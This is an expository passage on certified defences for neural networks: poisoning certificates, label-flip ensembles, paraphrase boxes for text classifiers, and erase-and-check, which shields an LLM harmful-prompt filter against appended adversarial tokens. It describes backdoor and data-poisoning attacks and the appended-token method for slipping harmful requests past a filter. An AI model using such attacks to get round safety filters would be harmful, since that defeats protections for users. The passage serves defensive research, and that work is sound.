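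For example, a model might have one weight, w, which starts at 0. Each step moves w halfway towards the average of the training values, which is 1 for clean data. The model is unsafe if w exceeds 1.5. The function B = w - 1.5 meets the first two conditions. If the attacker shifts every value by up to δ, a step from w ≤ 1.5 leads to at most (1.5 + 1 + δ)/2. This is at most 1.5 when δ ≤ 0.5, so the certified radius is 0.5. This radius is exact, because with a larger δ the weight could approach 1 + δ and become unsafe.

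Nobody can write down such a function for a real network, so Taheri and colleagues train a second network to act as B:

1. Train the classifier thousands of times on data poisoned to different degrees, and label the final weights safe or unsafe according to test accuracy.
2. Train B to meet the three conditions on these runs, up to a candidate value of δ.
3. Check B on fresh runs and record the worst margin by which it meets the conditions.
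4. Accept δ if B meets them on every fresh run. Otherwise, lower δ and try again.

If a sample of training runs contains no exceptions, it puts an upper limit on the share of exceptions among all possible runs, as in the earlier example with 300 random inputs. With 1,800 fresh runs and a one-in-10,000 risk of error, the limit is 0.5 percent. The table gives Taheri and colleagues' results at that level of risk. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers, and Bullseye Polytope is an attack that alters training images to make the network misclassify a chosen target. The empirical radius is the largest δ at which the sampled training runs stayed safe.

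| Test set and network | Attack | Images changed | Norm | Accuracy kept | Empirical radius | Certified radius | Exceptions, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | Projected gradient descent | 100% | l-infinity | 90% | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.5% |
| SVHN, fully connected | Backdoor | 10% | l-infinity | 80% | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.6% |
| SVHN, ResNet | Projected gradient descent | 90% | l2 | 75% | 1.21 | 0.92 | 1.3% |
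| CIFAR-10, ResNet | Bullseye Polytope | 20% | l2 | 70% | 0.61 | 0.52 | 1.5% |

The certified radius is larger if a lower accuracy is acceptable. For the ResNet on SVHN, it rises from 0.92 to 1.67 when the required accuracy is lowered to 60 percent.

Taheri and colleagues describe the guarantee as worst-case, but their proof exempts a small share of randomly drawn attack scenarios, and a real attacker would look for one of those. The sampled runs also include only attacks that the researchers could carry out, and a stronger attack might produce weights unlike any in the sample. The small gap between the two radii doesn't rule this out, because both come from the same attacks. The certified radius is therefore closer to a CLEVER score than to a sound certificate.

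This also affects their comparison with RAB, a randomized smoothing defence against backdoors. On MNIST at 80 percent accuracy, they report a radius of 0.15, compared with 0.10 for RAB. Their larger radius comes with a weaker guarantee, because RAB's guarantee covers every change within its limits, apart from sampling error.

The same procedure also works for attacks on a finished network, except that the program trains on clean data and alters the test images instead. Taheri and colleagues tried this on all three data sets with backdoor patterns and AutoAttack, and the limit on exceptions ranged from 0.3 to 4.5 percent. The result bounds the loss of accuracy under such attacks but does not certify any individual image.

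### Training with random steps

An untrained network guesses at random, so it is unsafe if "unsafe" means inaccurate. But the first condition requires B to be at most zero for that network. Taheri and colleagues avoid this conflict by comparing the network with a clean one at the same stage of training, which also guesses at random at the start. This is not fully convincing, because B depends only on the weights and can't give the same network different values at the start and end of training.

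A later version, Taheri and Zamani (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness Certificates against Adversarial Attacks*, lets B depend on the training step as well, which removes the difficulty. It also allows for randomness in training. For a chosen probability ρ, the conditions become:

- B is at most 1 - ρ at the start;
- B is at least 1 for unsafe weights at the last step;
- the average value of B never rises from one step to the next.

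If ρ is 0.95, the average of B is still at most 0.05 when training ends. If B is never negative, it can then reach 1 in at most 5 percent of training runs, so training ends safely with a probability of at least 95 percent. Taheri and Zamani again represent B by a network and check it on samples, using the same three data sets. The probability bound therefore has its own confidence level, and the objection about unseen attacks still applies.

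### Exact certificates for poisoning

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) avoids sampling by writing the entire training process as one mixed-integer program. A yes-or-no variable for each training example determines whether the attacker changes it, and other variables hold the weights after every step. The solver searches for the permitted changes that do the most damage. Because the weights are unknown, the program contains products of unknowns, which make it harder to solve than the programs Tjeng and colleagues used for trained networks.

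The solution gives the strongest possible attack and an exact guarantee, for one set of starting weights and one order of the training examples. So far this works only for tiny problems. Sosnin and colleagues tested models with a single linear layer and 80 to 320 training examples. On a set of 100 points, the solver proved within an hour that it had found the worst attack for up to five flipped labels. There are about 75 million ways to choose five labels from 100. With six or more flips, the solver still produced a valid bound. Earlier bounding methods could not guarantee any accuracy above zero in any of these experiments.

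Certificates scale much better if the attacker can only change labels. Rosenfeld (2020), in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*, trains many classifiers on randomly flipped labels and lets them vote. The larger the winning margin, the more flips the certificate covers. Another defence splits the training data into separate parts, without looking at the labels, and trains one classifier on each part. Each label the attacker flips can then change at most one vote. If 11 classifiers vote 8 to 3, two flips can at worst make the result 6 to 5, which leaves the decision unchanged.

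This count assumes that a single flip is always enough to change a vote. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) instead calculate how many flips it takes to change each classifier's vote. Suppose that changing the three least robust of the eight winning votes takes 4, 4 and 5 flips. An attacker then needs 13 flips to change the result, so the certificate covers up to 12.

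These numbers can be found because training an infinitely wide network is equivalent to a simpler method, in which the role of each label is easier to work out. With a regression loss and two classes labelled 1 and -1, the score for an input is a weighted sum of the training labels. Suppose four labels contribute 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and -0.1, for a total of 1.1. Flipping a label reverses its contribution, so flipping the first leaves 0.1, and flipping the second too gives -0.7. The decision is therefore guaranteed to survive one flip but not two, and a program can find this limit by sorting the contributions.

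On the median CIFAR-10 test image, ten such classifiers withstood up to 26.5 percent more flips than the older method certified with 1,000. The exact numbers hold only for infinitely wide networks. For ordinary networks, Mohgaonkar and colleagues have to use looser bounds on the weights.

| Method | What the attacker changes | Guarantee | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taheri and colleagues | Training images, each by up to δ | Limited loss of accuracy, with a small share of exceptions | ResNet with about 11 million weights, CIFAR-10 |
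| Sosnin and colleagues | Inputs, labels or both, in a limited number of examples | Exact worst case for one training run | Linear model, 320 examples |
| Mohgaonkar and colleagues | A limited number of labels | Exact number of flips for each input, if networks are infinitely wide | Voting ensembles, CIFAR-10 |

### What counts as a small change to a sentence

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers called its embedding. A program can certify an epsilon ball around these numbers, but epsilon is hard to interpret. Most points in the ball don't correspond to any token. If the ball is small, it may contain no other token, so the certificate covers no change that an attacker could type. A larger ball may include words with the opposite meaning, because words like "hot" and "cold" appear in similar sentences and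 often have similar embeddings. Adding a word changes the length of the input, so the new sentence lies outside the ball however large epsilon is.

Limiting the attacker to a list of permitted synonyms gives the changes a clearer meaning. Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models That Walk the Talk*, propose certificates of this kind for toxicity detection and gender bias. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since a ten-word sentence with five choices for each word has almost ten million versions. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead take the smallest convex region that contains the embeddings of a word and its synonyms, and combine the regions for all the words. The resulting set contains every version of the sentence, so a proof covers them all. It also contains points between the embeddings, so a counterexample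 may not be a sentence that anyone could write.

### Boxes around paraphrases

Another approach gives each whole sentence one embedding. A program collects paraphrases of a sentence, computes their embeddings and finds the smallest box that contains them. A verifier then checks whether a classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box. The safeNLP problems in the verification competition, which Ladner and colleagues ran, are of this type and use the small sentence classifiers described earlier.

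A verifier can sometimes certify a box around a sentence and its paraphrases when it can't certify an l-infinity ball that contains them. Suppose the small network from the first section classifies sentences with two-number embeddings. A sentence lies at (0, 0) and its two paraphrases lie at (0.3, -0.6) and (-0.2, 0.4). An l-infinity ball around the sentence needs an epsilon of 0.6 to include both paraphrases, and that ball contains an adversarial example. In the smallest box around the three points, x1 is at most 0.3 and x2 lies between -0.6 and 0.4. Class B scores at most 0.9 there, so the margin is at least 0.1 and the verifier can certify the whole box.

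The box may still exclude a new paraphrase or include a sentence with a different meaning. In *NLP verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) call this mismatch the "embedding gap" and propose ways to measure and reduce its effects. The language model that computes the embeddings remains unverified, so nobody has proved anything about paraphrases in general. The lack of verification matters less for a sentence that has already arrived, because the program can compute its embedding and check whether it lies in the box.

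### Deleting words from a prompt

Erase-and-check, which Aounon Kumar and colleagues published in 2024, does not use embeddings. It protects a filter that screens prompts for harmful requests before they reach a language model. An attacker may try to get a request past the filter by adding a string of apparently meaningless tokens to the end. Erase-and-check therefore runs the filter on the prompt as received, then on versions with the last token removed, the last two removed, and so on up to a limit of d tokens. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version.

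If the filter flags the original request, the method will also reject that request with up to d tokens added to the end, because one of the shortened versions it checks is the original request. The proof doesn't depend on the filter's design. The guarantee is one-sided, like Pfrommer's for spam. It doesn't cover a harmful request that the filter misses even without added tokens, or one that the attacker has reworded. The method may also reject a harmless prompt because the filter flags one of its shortened versions.

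The amount of computation depends on where the attacker can add tokens. For a prompt of 100 tokens and a limit of 20 added tokens, the filter must run 21 times if the attacker can add tokens only at the end, and 1,811 times if the attacker can insert one block anywhere. If the added tokens can be scattered throughout the prompt, the filter must check more than 10^20 versions. Ladner and Althoff cite the method as an example of how poorly certified defences scale.

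### Certificates inside language models

To certify a language model itself, a verifier has to follow a set of embeddings through its layers. Many verifiers represent this set as a zonotope. As *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) explains, a zonotope consists of a centre and several directions, and contains every point reached by moving between -1 and 1 times along each direction. Neurons that depend on the same input share the same directions, which intervals would lose. In the small network at the origin, B's score becomes

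epsilon + epsilon·e1 + (epsilon/2)·(e3 + e4),

where e1, e3 and e4 lie between -1 and 1. The first multiplier comes from x1, and the other two allow for error in the uncertain ReLUs. The multiplier for x2 has cancelled out. The score is at most 3 epsilon, the same bound as with the triangles.

Attention layers are harder to bound. They use softmax to turn scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and then compute a weighted average. Suppose two tokens have the values 10 and 9, and each weight can lie between 0.12 and 0.88. A verifier that bounds the weights separately has to allow 0.88 for both, which gives a total of 16.7, while the true maximum is 9.88. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) proved that when each score has its own range, the exact maximum occurs with every score at one end of its range. The number of combinations to check grows only in proportion to the number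 of tokens.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies zonotopes to all 12 blocks of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, and checks whether the most likely next token out of 50,257 stays the same. It certifies 20 of 50 inputs at a radius of 0.002 around the embeddings, which is probably too small to include any other word.

The method also relies on a safety multiplier chosen by experiment. A multiplier of 1.5 would have certified 27 of the 50 inputs, but the researchers used 2 because smaller values had led to false certificates. At 2, they found no false certificates in 450 tests on GPT-2 and a much smaller model, which is useful evidence that the method is sound but doesn't prove it.

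Ladner and Althoff reached larger models by verifying one layer at a time. They studied the simpler networks that researchers train to imitate a layer and show which concepts it uses. They proved an upper limit on the difference between the imitation and the original for all inputs in a set around a sentence. They computed these limits for models as large as Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion weights. When they took the limit into account while training an imitation of one GPT-2 layer, it fell by about 90 percent.

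These results don't yet combine into a certificate for the whole model. Such a certificate would require the outputs that one block can produce to fit inside the set of inputs verified for the next block. At the sixth layer of GPT-2, the verified set was about five times too small.

Tighter bounds alone would not be enough, because the models are often not robust. Ladner and Althoff found that replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's predicted next token in 21 percent of cases, so no sound method could certify those predictions. Some of the changes may be harmless, since a different wording can reasonably lead to a different next word. A certificate for a text generator would therefore need to cover something closer to the meaning of the whole answer, which is harder to define than an unchanged class.
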